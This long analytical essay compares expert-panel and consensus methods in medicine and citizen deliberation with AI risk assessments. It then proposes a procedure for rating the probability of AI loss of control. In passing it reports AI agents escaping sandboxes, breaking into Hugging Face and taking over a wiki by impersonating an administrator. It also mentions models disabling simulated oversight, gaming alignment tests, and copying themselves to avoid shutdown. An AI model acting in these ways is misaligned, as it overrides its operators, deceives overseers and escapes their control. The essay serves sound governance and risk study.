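Explaining the disagreement is useful if the explanation is specific enough to change what somebody does. The institute's results suggest that tests for dangerous abilities are a good use of money, because both groups would learn something from them, and that some popular arguments are not worth the time. The answers to six of the questions would not have changed either group's median estimate. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI models.

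Explosive growth is an even better example. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The 22 participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. People who disagree about whether such growth will happen should probably first discuss what they would conclude from it.

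"Different worldviews" is a much less useful explanation because it doesn't tell anyone what to investigate next. Neither does a gap between two percentages that are both mostly guesses. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single figure doesn't show how wide that range is. Blake and Yael might have disagreed less, or at least more informatively, if each had given a range.

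It would also be unfair to call the project a failure because so few people changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none. The other 41% or so described a more complicated outcome, and some of them said they had learned when each side's theory held. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on forecasts for the year 2100, so a small shift was the most the institute could reasonably expect.

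The disagreement may not matter for some decisions. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high. That is a strong argument for cheap precautions such as testing, but a weaker one for a long pause in AI development. A government would have to weigh the lives at risk against the medicines and economic growth a pause would delay, and might well decide differently at 1% than at 25%.

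## What the cases share and where they differ

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with two sets of forecasts side by side, and nobody had to sign a joint conclusion. An NIH panel had to have one ready by the third morning. The formats differ in several other ways too:

| Case | Who frames the question | Who judges | Disputed terms | Dissent | Time taken | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
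| NIH program | NIH staff, outside experts and the panel's chair | 10–15 professionals and public representatives with no published position | No separate step | Optional minority report, used three times by 1997 | 12–15 months of planning, then two and a half days | Little change in doctors' practice |
| Rating panels | Researchers, with clinicians' help | Usually nine doctors | Written definitions, which the panel can revise | Spread of ratings; a split counts as "uncertain" | At least six months for a new review, then a day or two | Moderate agreement between parallel panels on inappropriate use |
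| Sepsis task force | The task force itself, set up by two specialist societies | 19 specialists | Discussion, tests on patient records, votes | Published vote counts | About two years | 31 societies endorsed the definition; Medicare kept an older term |
| Danish conference | The Board picks the topic; citizens write the questions | About 14 lay citizens | Citizens question experts in public | Usually hidden in a joint text | About eight days over three months | Some influence on parliament, none in 2003 |
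| Citizens' panels on AI (Belgium, Switzerland) | Organisers ask broadly; citizens choose themes | 60 and 40 people drawn by lot | Mostly left undefined | Belgium gave objectors' reasons but no counts | Four to six days | Members grew more favourable to AI, but there was no control group |
| The two AI assessments | Governments set the mandate; experts choose the contents | Writers under one chair; 40 UN appointees | Defined in the safety report, less so by the UN panel | Rival published views, but no named dissenters | About a year; four months | None |
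| Delphi study | Researchers | 272 experts | A detailed scale, which experts still read differently | Distributions and anonymous comments | Three months | None outside the panel |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers; participants propose cruxes | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | Written definitions and several alternative outcomes | Both sides' forecasts and reasons | Two months | Medians moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20% |

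The evidence in the last column is the weakest. RAND checked doctors' records and Joss questioned Danish members of parliament, but hardly anyone has studied whether the other formats changed what their intended users did. The cases also differ in many respects at once, so it's hard to attribute any result to a single feature. They can suggest patterns, but one good counter-example should count heavily against any such pattern.

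### Framing and deliberation

The choice of question often seems to affect the outcome more than the discussion does. The adversarial collaboration offers the cleanest comparison, because the same people answered several questions. Two months of argument raised the sceptics' median by 0.02 percentage points. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30%. Different questions should get different answers, but the impression of the sceptics that a reader takes from only one of these figures will depend on what the organisers chose to ask.

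The Delphi researchers made a similar choice before their main survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tested the severity scale on six experts and then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. Some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is worse than "severe" but not "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the thresholds could move risks across the 10% line. The headline count of 18 risks therefore depends partly on thresholds set by the researchers rather than by the 272 experts.

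NIH's planners could also keep a subject off the agenda. Jacoby describes a 1984 conference on limb-saving cancer operations. The panel discussed how to stop the disease returning but avoided discussing amputees' quality of life, which mattered greatly to patients choosing between treatments.

Panel meetings sometimes change few ratings. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, two panels rated spinal manipulation and mobilization for chronic back and neck pain. At their in-person meetings, the panelists changed 3% of the ratings for back pain and 9% for neck pain. But these panels had already rated the treatments in 2015, so most members had probably made up their minds. Discussion may matter more when the question is new. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) found in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* that agreement rose over two rounds when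 a Dutch panel rated heart procedures for 1,126 kinds of case.

The Danish conference on environmental economics is a better counter-example. The Board's framing made outright rejection unlikely, yet public questioning revealed that the economists disagreed about the discount rate. At two NIH conferences, the audience had a passage on aspirin and a missing mortality figure added to the final statements. Deliberation mattered in all three cases because someone other than the planners could raise an awkward point.

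### Independence and knowledge

NIH excluded people with published positions because it wanted impartial judges, and specialists tend to rate their own procedures more favourably than other doctors do. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, reanalysed the ratings of a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 kinds of case, the three vascular surgeons rated the operation's appropriateness at 5.1 out of 9 on average, and the six other doctors rated it at 4.5. When the panel rated how necessary the operation was in 221 kinds of case, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors 5.8.

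A panel without the surgeons would have been more sceptical but would have lacked the people who knew the operation best. The ratings don't show which group was more accurate.

Independent panels don't persuade every audience, either. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, argue that NIH panels lost credibility with practising doctors and patients by giving more weight to research findings than to clinical experience. They were promoting their own panel process, so they had a reason to stress NIH's faults. But the sepsis task force supports their point that users want their own experience represented. Its specialist members won wide endorsement, but not from groups representing emergency doctors and Latin American hospitals, which had no members on it. A more neutral panel might not have anticipated these groups' practical objections.

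Lay people also seem to need less expertise to question a technical claim than to make one. The Danish citizens were not economists, but they could ask the economists to justify their assumptions and notice when the answers differed. The Belgian citizens had more trouble when they made a technical claim themselves, that AI is less prone to error than humans in medicine.

### What happens to dissent

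A panel that has to produce one text can always agree on a sentence that avoids the hard question. In 1992 an NIH panel endorsed keyhole gallbladder surgery as largely safe if the surgeon was competent. Jacoby complains that the statement did not tell patients how to choose a competent surgeon, even though the operation was new and spreading quickly. Coulter and colleagues blame such gaps on the pressure to agree.

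NIH did allow dissent, however, and the mammography conference produced the most detailed signed dissent in any of these cases. The two people who signed it had backed the overnight draft and dissented only in the following weeks, so the deadline may have hidden as much disagreement as the demand for a single text did. But more time alone is not enough, since the UN panel had about four months and still reported no dissent in detail.

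Panels that vote can lose dissent in a different way. Herrin and colleagues warn that summary ratings may "disguise marked underlying disagreements" between groups of doctors. In their example, the split between the surgeons and the rest of the panel explained why its verdicts differed so much from the surgical societies' recommendations, but a reader could not have seen that split from the combined ratings alone.

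Ratings are useful for recording how many people disagree, and minority reports for recording why. The adversarial collaboration recorded both, but it had only 22 participants, and they were not asked for a joint conclusion.

### A body waiting for the answer

Panels seem more likely to affect policy when a decision-maker is waiting for their answer. Medicare needed to decide whether to pay for liver transplants, and it acted soon after NIH's panel reported. The Danish prime minister requested a conference on water pollution, and it also had a quick effect in parliament. Nobody with the power to act had asked for the Boston or Swiss panels' advice, and nobody has traced a policy to either of them.

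Official support for a consensus process does not ensure that policymakers follow its conclusions. The director of the National Cancer Institute asked for the mammography conference, but nine weeks later the institute adopted advice that the panel had declined to give. The French government promised a public debate on genetically modified crops and then largely kept its existing policy. Blok suggests that Danish politicians ignored the citizens' document on environmental economics partly because the government was already committed to the method, though he adds that the document may still have had some influence through press coverage and interest among environmental professionals.

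A decision-maker waiting for a panel's answer may already want a particular one. If the panel gives that answer, it will look influential even if the decision would have been the same without it. Markle and Chubin suspected that this happened with the liver transplant conference. A decision-maker who changed course because of a panel's unwelcome advice would be better evidence of influence, but none of these cases clearly shows this.

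In 1990 a committee's review of the NIH program, published by the National Academies, advised NIH to work more closely with users by asking the wider health system to suggest topics, questions, panelists and speakers. This would make people more likely to use the answer, but it would also give those who wanted a particular answer more opportunities to influence the question.

### How evidence about AI differs from medical evidence

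The mammography panelists could argue about eight randomised trials, but nobody can randomly assign some societies to develop advanced AI and compare them with the rest. NIH required an adequate base of scientific evidence for a consensus conference, so it would probably have considered most questions about AI catastrophe unsuitable for one. For topics without such a base, NIH had a separate format, the state-of-the-science conference, which followed almost the same procedure but aimed mainly to summarise what researchers knew and recommend further studies.

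Some questions in the AI debate can be tested by experiment, such as whether a model will disable a simulated oversight system. Many medical questions, meanwhile, lack answers from trials. The RAND/UCLA panels handled such questions by judging each kind of patient separately and leaving some verdicts "uncertain". No trial could show the Danish citizens the environmental damage 50 years ahead, so they asked economists to be open about their uncertainties.

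Medicine also has outcomes that recur. The sepsis researchers could test rival criteria against thousands of recorded deaths, but AI has caused no catastrophes against which to test rival definitions.

Some medical terms have the same problem. *Conducting Online Expert panels* describes four panels that separately considered which of 11 features define continuous quality improvement, a step-by-step approach to improving health care. All four reached the same verdict on only five features. Their kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.36, compared with about 0.5 for the heart and hysterectomy panels on inappropriate treatment. The figure is imprecise because there were so few features, but it suggests that experts can struggle to define a term even in a well-established field. Comparing several panels did show which features were in dispute. The adversarial collaborators had no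 past catastrophes to study, so they looked for cruxes instead.

AI also changes faster than most of the treatments that NIH assessed. The mammography trials were still relevant decades after they began, whereas the International AI Safety Report was only a few months old when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel published a short brief on the incident instead of waiting for its next annual report.

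NIH had a milder version of this problem. Coulter and colleagues point out that its conferences were too expensive to repeat often, so their findings could become obsolete where technology was changing quickly. The liver transplant panel, which had few results for the new drug, dealt with this risk by asking for continuing evaluation.

Medical panels write for a profession that can apply their advice. A doctor can follow a new recommendation at the next appointment, whereas acting on advice about severe AI risks depends largely on a few companies and governments. But even strong evidence often changes medical practice only slightly. A National Academies publication describes Harvey Fineberg's review of ten studies of medical practice before and after a randomised trial. Four found a marked change, but in two of those the change did not follow the trial. Five found small changes that fitted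 existing trends, and one found no change.

Of the AI panels, Snohomish County's came closest to having users who could apply its advice directly, though the county has little say over how companies build the models.

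## A worked procedure for one disputed AI risk question

People who design expert panels on AI usually start from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Bommasani would give the work of such a panel to NeurIPS, a yearly AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and begin with three inexpensive trials. In the first, a working group would meet all year and report at the conference. In the second, a special track would take papers that try to settle a policy question. In the third, opposing experts would debate in front of the attendees, and the organisers would survey researchers' opinions before and after the conference. Bommasani also adopts three IPCC practices: open nominations, early declarations of conflicts of interest, and the scientists' right to veto changes that governments want to make to a summary.

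Bommasani would stick to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and leave out whether governments should regulate AI. To those who think AI researchers are too divided, Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, but this offers little reassurance because the IPCC has been at work since 1988. Bommasani's better reply is that opponents can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer, as the adversarial collaborators of 2023 did when they looked for cruxes.

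*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a design for the UN's AI panel while governments were still negotiating it. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write a yearly report that included every credible position, and one of its working groups would produce an agreed definition of risk. A council of 40 states would approve the report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and a two-thirds majority could change the wording. This means 27 governments could rewrite a sentence over the experts' objections, whereas the IPCC's scientists can block such changes. The UN chose a panel of 40 individual experts instead.

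In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the same Oxford group, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues doubt that one body can be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. They propose that the UN follow the IPCC's model, with governments closely involved and several years between reports, while independent scientists elsewhere write a yearly report on the most advanced systems.

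Velasco and colleagues, three of whom work at the UN's own university, prefer to separate assessing evidence from setting safety limits. The UN's radiation committee has done this since 1955, leaving the limits to other bodies. As a warning, they cite a world assessment of agriculture that involved more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, which criticised industrial farming.

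All four proposals cover institutions and membership in detail. None explains what a panel should do when its members interpret the question differently, and only Bommasani proposes that opposing experts argue in public. A fuller procedure can take the missing parts from medicine, Danish technology assessment and forecasting.

Suppose a parliament must decide within a year whether to make companies prove they can shut down an AI agent before letting it work unsupervised. It asks the national academy of sciences, "How likely is a serious loss of human control over an AI system by 2030?" The parliament will probably read the answer because it has a decision to make, as Medicare did when it was waiting for the liver transplant panel.

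### Two definitions from two camps

The academy can't start by polling experts, because official documents already use "loss of control" in at least three ways. It also shouldn't pick a definition itself. Instead it asks two teams, each made up of people who use the term in a particular way, to write down what they mean. Suppose they produce these:

- Breach: between January 2027 and December 2030, an AI system does something its operator has forbidden on computers that belong to somebody else, and the episode causes at least $1 million of damage in total.
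- Lasting loss: a breach occurs, and the system is still running 30 days after its developer and at least one government began trying to stop it.

The details prevent known mistakes. Without a start date, some experts would count the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and answer 100%. The question includes the words "in total" because participants in the MIT Delphi study read a financial threshold as a yearly figure. The academy also asks the second team to build on the first team's wording so that every lasting loss also counts as a breach, which lets anyone check an expert's two answers against each other.

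Each team also has to explain how its definition treats past incidents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major cases of AI agents escaping their sandboxes and taking unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. They imitated an administrator's user name by swapping in a Cyrillic letter. The damage presumably fell far short of $1 million, so the takeover would not count as a breach. If the first team thinks the takeover should count, it has to change the definition before anyone rates it.

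Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it personifies software and hides other problems. Three weeks later, a US Senate subcommittee used the word in the title of its hearing on the incidents. Moody and the senators could both use a definition that describes events without judging the agents' character.

This step follows the example of the sepsis task force, which found a test that supporters of rival criteria could accept. But the task force left out emergency doctors and then failed to win their organisation's endorsement. The academy should avoid the same omission by including security engineers and regulators on the teams, since they would have to decide whether a real incident qualified.

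### Private ratings

The academy now picks nine experts, four known to be sceptical about severe AI risk, four known to be worried, and one in between. Working alone, as the RAND/UCLA panelists did, each expert gives three probabilities, one for the parliament's original question and one for each of the two definitions. The academy publishes the ratings with each expert's camp, because the aneurysm panel showed how much a verdict can depend on who is rating.

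The academy also fixes its rules in advance. The experts agree if at least seven of them give answers in the same band (under 1%, 1–10%, 10–50%, 50–90% or over 90%). They are split if at least three answer under 1% and at least three answer over 10%.

All the ratings in this table are invented:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 97% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.8% | 96% | 15% | 20% | 98% | 40% | No agreement |
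| Breach | 97% | 92% | 95% | 88% | 96% | 99% | 93% | 98% | 95% | Agreement: over 90% |
| Lasting loss | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Split |

Expert 1 looks much more worried than Expert 9 on the original question because Expert 1 was thinking of a breach and Expert 9 of a lasting loss. Once both use the same definitions, they agree about breaches, but Expert 9 gives lasting loss 400 times the probability that Expert 1 does. The median for lasting loss is 3%, which is one expert's answer and far from most of the others.

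Because every lasting loss is also a breach, dividing an expert's probability of a lasting loss by their probability of a breach gives the chance of a lasting loss if there is at least one breach. That chance is about 42% for Expert 9 (40 ÷ 95) and about 0.1% for Expert 1 (0.1 ÷ 97). Both expect AI systems to get out, but they disagree about whether people could then stop them. The academy's hearing should focus on that disagreement, which the original question would not have revealed.

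### A hearing on the point in dispute

The academy seats a neutral panel of 12, which might include statisticians, epidemiologists, aviation safety engineers and a retired judge. None of them has taken a public position on AI catastrophe or received money from an AI company. They hear the two camps and write the statement, but do not need to forecast anything themselves.

The hearing is modelled on the science court, which NIH never set up. Each camp chooses an advocate, who reduces its case to a numbered list of factual claims, and the opposing advocate accepts or challenges each one. The sceptics' advocate might accept that agents have escaped from sandboxes, but challenge the claim that a model could copy itself to rented computers and run there for a month. The hearing covers only the challenged claims.

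The sceptics might claim in turn that recent models do well on alignment tests. The other advocate could accept the scores but dispute what they show. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game such tests. Cotra also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A panel that heard only the scores could therefore be badly misled.

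The procedure includes cross-examination mainly because of the cholesterol conference, where nobody had the job of asking how a drug trial in high-risk men could support a diet for children. In Denmark, follow-up questions revealed that economists who claimed to agree used different discount rates. The academy pays its witnesses to stay for the whole hearing because many experts in Boston left after their own talks.

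An ordinary parliamentary hearing would be quicker. The president of the evaluation group METR testified at a U.S. Senate hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Such testimony puts useful facts on the record, but the legislators who ask the questions rarely have the time or knowledge to question a witness on each claim in a technical case.

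Letting advocates argue could bring back the quarrels that ruined NIH's balanced panels. The risk is smaller here because the advocates don't have to agree on a text. The nine experts rate the questions again after the hearing, and the academy publishes both rounds, so readers can see whether the arguments changed anyone's ratings.

### What the panel writes

The panel numbers every sentence and sorts its findings by what sort of agreement or disagreement they describe. With the invented ratings, and assuming they did not change after the hearing, part of the statement might read:

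1. Agreed: AI systems have already acted without permission on other people's computers. Eight of nine experts put the chance of a breach by the end of 2030 above 90%.
2. Factual disagreement: experts do not agree on whether people could stop an escaped system within 30 days. Shutdown trials on a realistic network would help to settle this.
3. Definitional disagreement: the four experts who answered the original question with more than 90% were thinking of a breach.
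4. Value disagreement: some experts would accept a 1% chance of a lasting loss in return for faster medical research, and others would not.

The mammography panel shows why the sorting is worth the effort. Its members disagreed about the facts, the meaning of DCIS and the standard of proof, and readers could tell these disagreements apart only by comparing the majority's text with the minority's.

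The panel prints the lowest and highest ratings next to the median. Bommasani reports the criticism that IPCC authors concentrate on expected outcomes because they can agree on numbers for those, and so may play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts also disagree most about the extreme risks. A panel that published only the 3% median would hide the answers of both the worried camp and the sceptics.

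The panel must also report unproven suspicions and note how strong the evidence for them is. Otherwise it could leave out a warning as useful as the one about aspirin and Reye's syndrome. But the panel does not recommend a law, leaving that to the parliament, as the radiation committee leaves safety limits to others.

Members then have two weeks to write signed dissents, because both mammography dissenters supported the overnight draft and changed their minds later. Dissenters have to name the numbered sentence they reject, and the majority has to answer them, which the mammography majority never did. The 2024 interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* had no such rule. Pouget and colleagues quote the Irish representative's published concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could not tell from this which claims the representative thought were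 wrong.

### Asking citizens what they would accept

The parliament still doesn't know how much risk the public would tolerate, and the experts have no special authority on that. So the academy draws several groups of citizens by lot in different regions. Unlike the Belgian and Swiss organisers, it arranges for both advocates to speak to each group.

The citizens decide whether they would allow unsupervised agents if the probability of a lasting loss were 0.5%, whether they would if it were 20%, and which benefits would make the risk worth taking. They do not estimate the probability themselves. Each group votes and gives its reasons, and the academy publishes the votes and the reasons.

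These answers are useful even though the experts remain split. If the citizens refuse at both levels, the parliament can act without waiting for the experts to agree. If they accept 0.5% and refuse 20%, the decision depends largely on the dispute about stopping an escaped system, so the parliament has a good reason to pay for the shutdown trials. Citizens may find small probabilities hard to think about, so the academy should also state them as frequencies, such as 1 in 200.

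### Challenges and an expiry date

After publication, anyone may challenge a numbered sentence by giving a reason or new evidence. Staff group similar challenges together, since a campaign could send thousands, and the panel answers each group within 60 days. The academy publishes the challenge, the answer and any change of wording beside the original. Critics of the NIH child health panel could send written objections, but nobody had to answer them one by one. Outsiders who challenge the two main AI assessments aren't promised a reply either.

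METR's work on Anthropic shows how much a critic can get from an exchange like this. METR (2026) found that one section of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised an internal survey on the use of Anthropic's models for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished material that Anthropic supplied, including the survey questions and an internal review of the report. An ordinary reader could not have obtained these, so the panel must have a duty to reply that does not depend on the critic's connections.

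The statement lapses after a year, whereas NIH left its old ones standing without updates. Some events also trigger an early review:

- an incident that meets either definition;
- a finding by independent evaluators that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory;
- a shutdown trial that fails.

The second event was the best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, so such a finding should move at least some people in both camps. In an early review, the experts re-rate only the affected questions, and the panel hears only the affected claims. Similarly, Morse and colleagues propose short reports on urgent topics, which working groups could write in less than the usual six months.

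### Can a panel keep up?

The procedure would take about five months if the citizens met while the panel was drafting. AI may change a good deal in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, a statement would go out of date in half the time.

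The best reply is that some parts of the statement go out of date faster than others. A new model does not change what "breach" means or turn a value disagreement into a factual one. The ratings do go out of date, but nine people can redo them online in a week. The academy could therefore let the ratings expire after six months and the rest of the statement after a year.

The triggers are harder to defend, because they depend on someone noticing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators could miss a dangerous ability, in which case no early review would take place. A fixed expiry date limits the damage, since it does not depend on tests. But a regulator who has to respond to an incident within a week needs an emergency team, because no version of this procedure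 would be quick enough.

### Evidence that only companies have

Much of the evidence the panel would want is confidential. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR data on how it trains its models, test scores for unreleased models and its own forecasts. METR also interviewed staff. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

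METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know where the gaps are and have some reason to believe METR, which has criticised Anthropic's reports before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

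The assessment is therefore fairly credible, but outsiders can contest only part of it. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Someone who suspects that METR overlooked one cannot check. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion particularly necessary.

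The terms of access also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So companies sometimes agree to more openness, and METR had already announced a plan for regular industry-wide assessments in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

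Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before passing the data on. The academy could go further and appoint two intermediaries, one nominated by each camp. Both would examine the confidential evidence and report separately on roughly how much it would raise or lower their ratings. If a sceptic and a worried expert both raised theirs, readers would learn something important without seeing the data. The panel would also mark every sentence in its statement that depends on confidential evidence.

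This reply works only if companies cooperate. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic's full evidence, and a parliament with similar powers could threaten to do the same. That might get the evidence to the panel, but the public still might not see it. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Two opposing examiners would make the judgment more trustworthy, but it would still be opaque.

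### Finding people without a stake

Most people who understand advanced AI work for a company that builds it, depend on grants from donors with a view on it, or have argued publicly about it. Morse and colleagues would bar from the main committee anyone who currently works for a company or government, or earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could serve, even if they left an AI company last month. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society, because people at companies know things that others do not.

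The procedure avoids part of this problem by giving people with a stake the jobs where their bias does least harm. They write the definitions, rate the probabilities and argue the case, either under their own names or with their camp disclosed. Only the 12 panelists have to be neutral, and they need to be good at weighing evidence but don't need to know how to build AI.

Neutral panelists still depend on the people they hear, so an unusually good advocate could mislead them. Publishing the list of accepted and challenged claims helps, because outside experts can then spot claims that the losing advocate should have challenged. The academy's funding matters too. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, and would manage this roughly as the conference manages its reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a conference cannot step aside from its main source of income the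 way a reviewer can hand off a paper, so an academy with public funding would be a better host.

### Can readers just pick the number they like?

A campaigner could quote the experts' 95% for a breach, and an AI company could quote the 3% for a lasting loss. Both would be quoting the statement correctly. Using only one definition would make this harder, but it would force the academy to choose a side before the hearing. People would also go on using the other definition, just as Medicare kept using "severe sepsis" after the task force had dropped it.

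The academy can limit the selective quoting by always printing the two figures together. Its headline could be "Experts expect AI systems to break out, but disagree about whether people could stop them." The parliament should also announce before the ratings which definition its decision depends on. For a rule about shutting agents down, that would presumably be lasting loss. A legislator who later switches to the breach figure will have to explain why.

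### Would the word "consensus" silence good dissent?

Once an academy announces a consensus, journalists and officials may treat anyone who disagrees as a crank. Pressure to agree can also affect what the report says. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. The evidence on AI is thinner than on climate, so a panel could easily give official endorsement to the wrong side.

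The academy should therefore leave "consensus" out of the title, much as Fitch and colleagues rejected "consensus method" as a name for the RAND/UCLA procedure. It should print the number of panelists who support each sentence and mention the main dissent in the press release. Mentioning the dissent can create the opposite problem by giving one stubborn panelist as much attention as the other 11. The printed numbers help prevent this, as does the rule that a dissenter must reject a particular sentence and give a reason that others can check.

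Nobody ever assessed whether the NIH panels' conclusions were accurate. The academy can check its experts' forecasts, because both of its definitions have a closing date. In January 2031 it should publish what happened alongside each of the nine forecasts. A single outcome will not prove that a forecast of 3% or 20% was right, but records from many questions would show whether the dissenters deserved more attention than they got.
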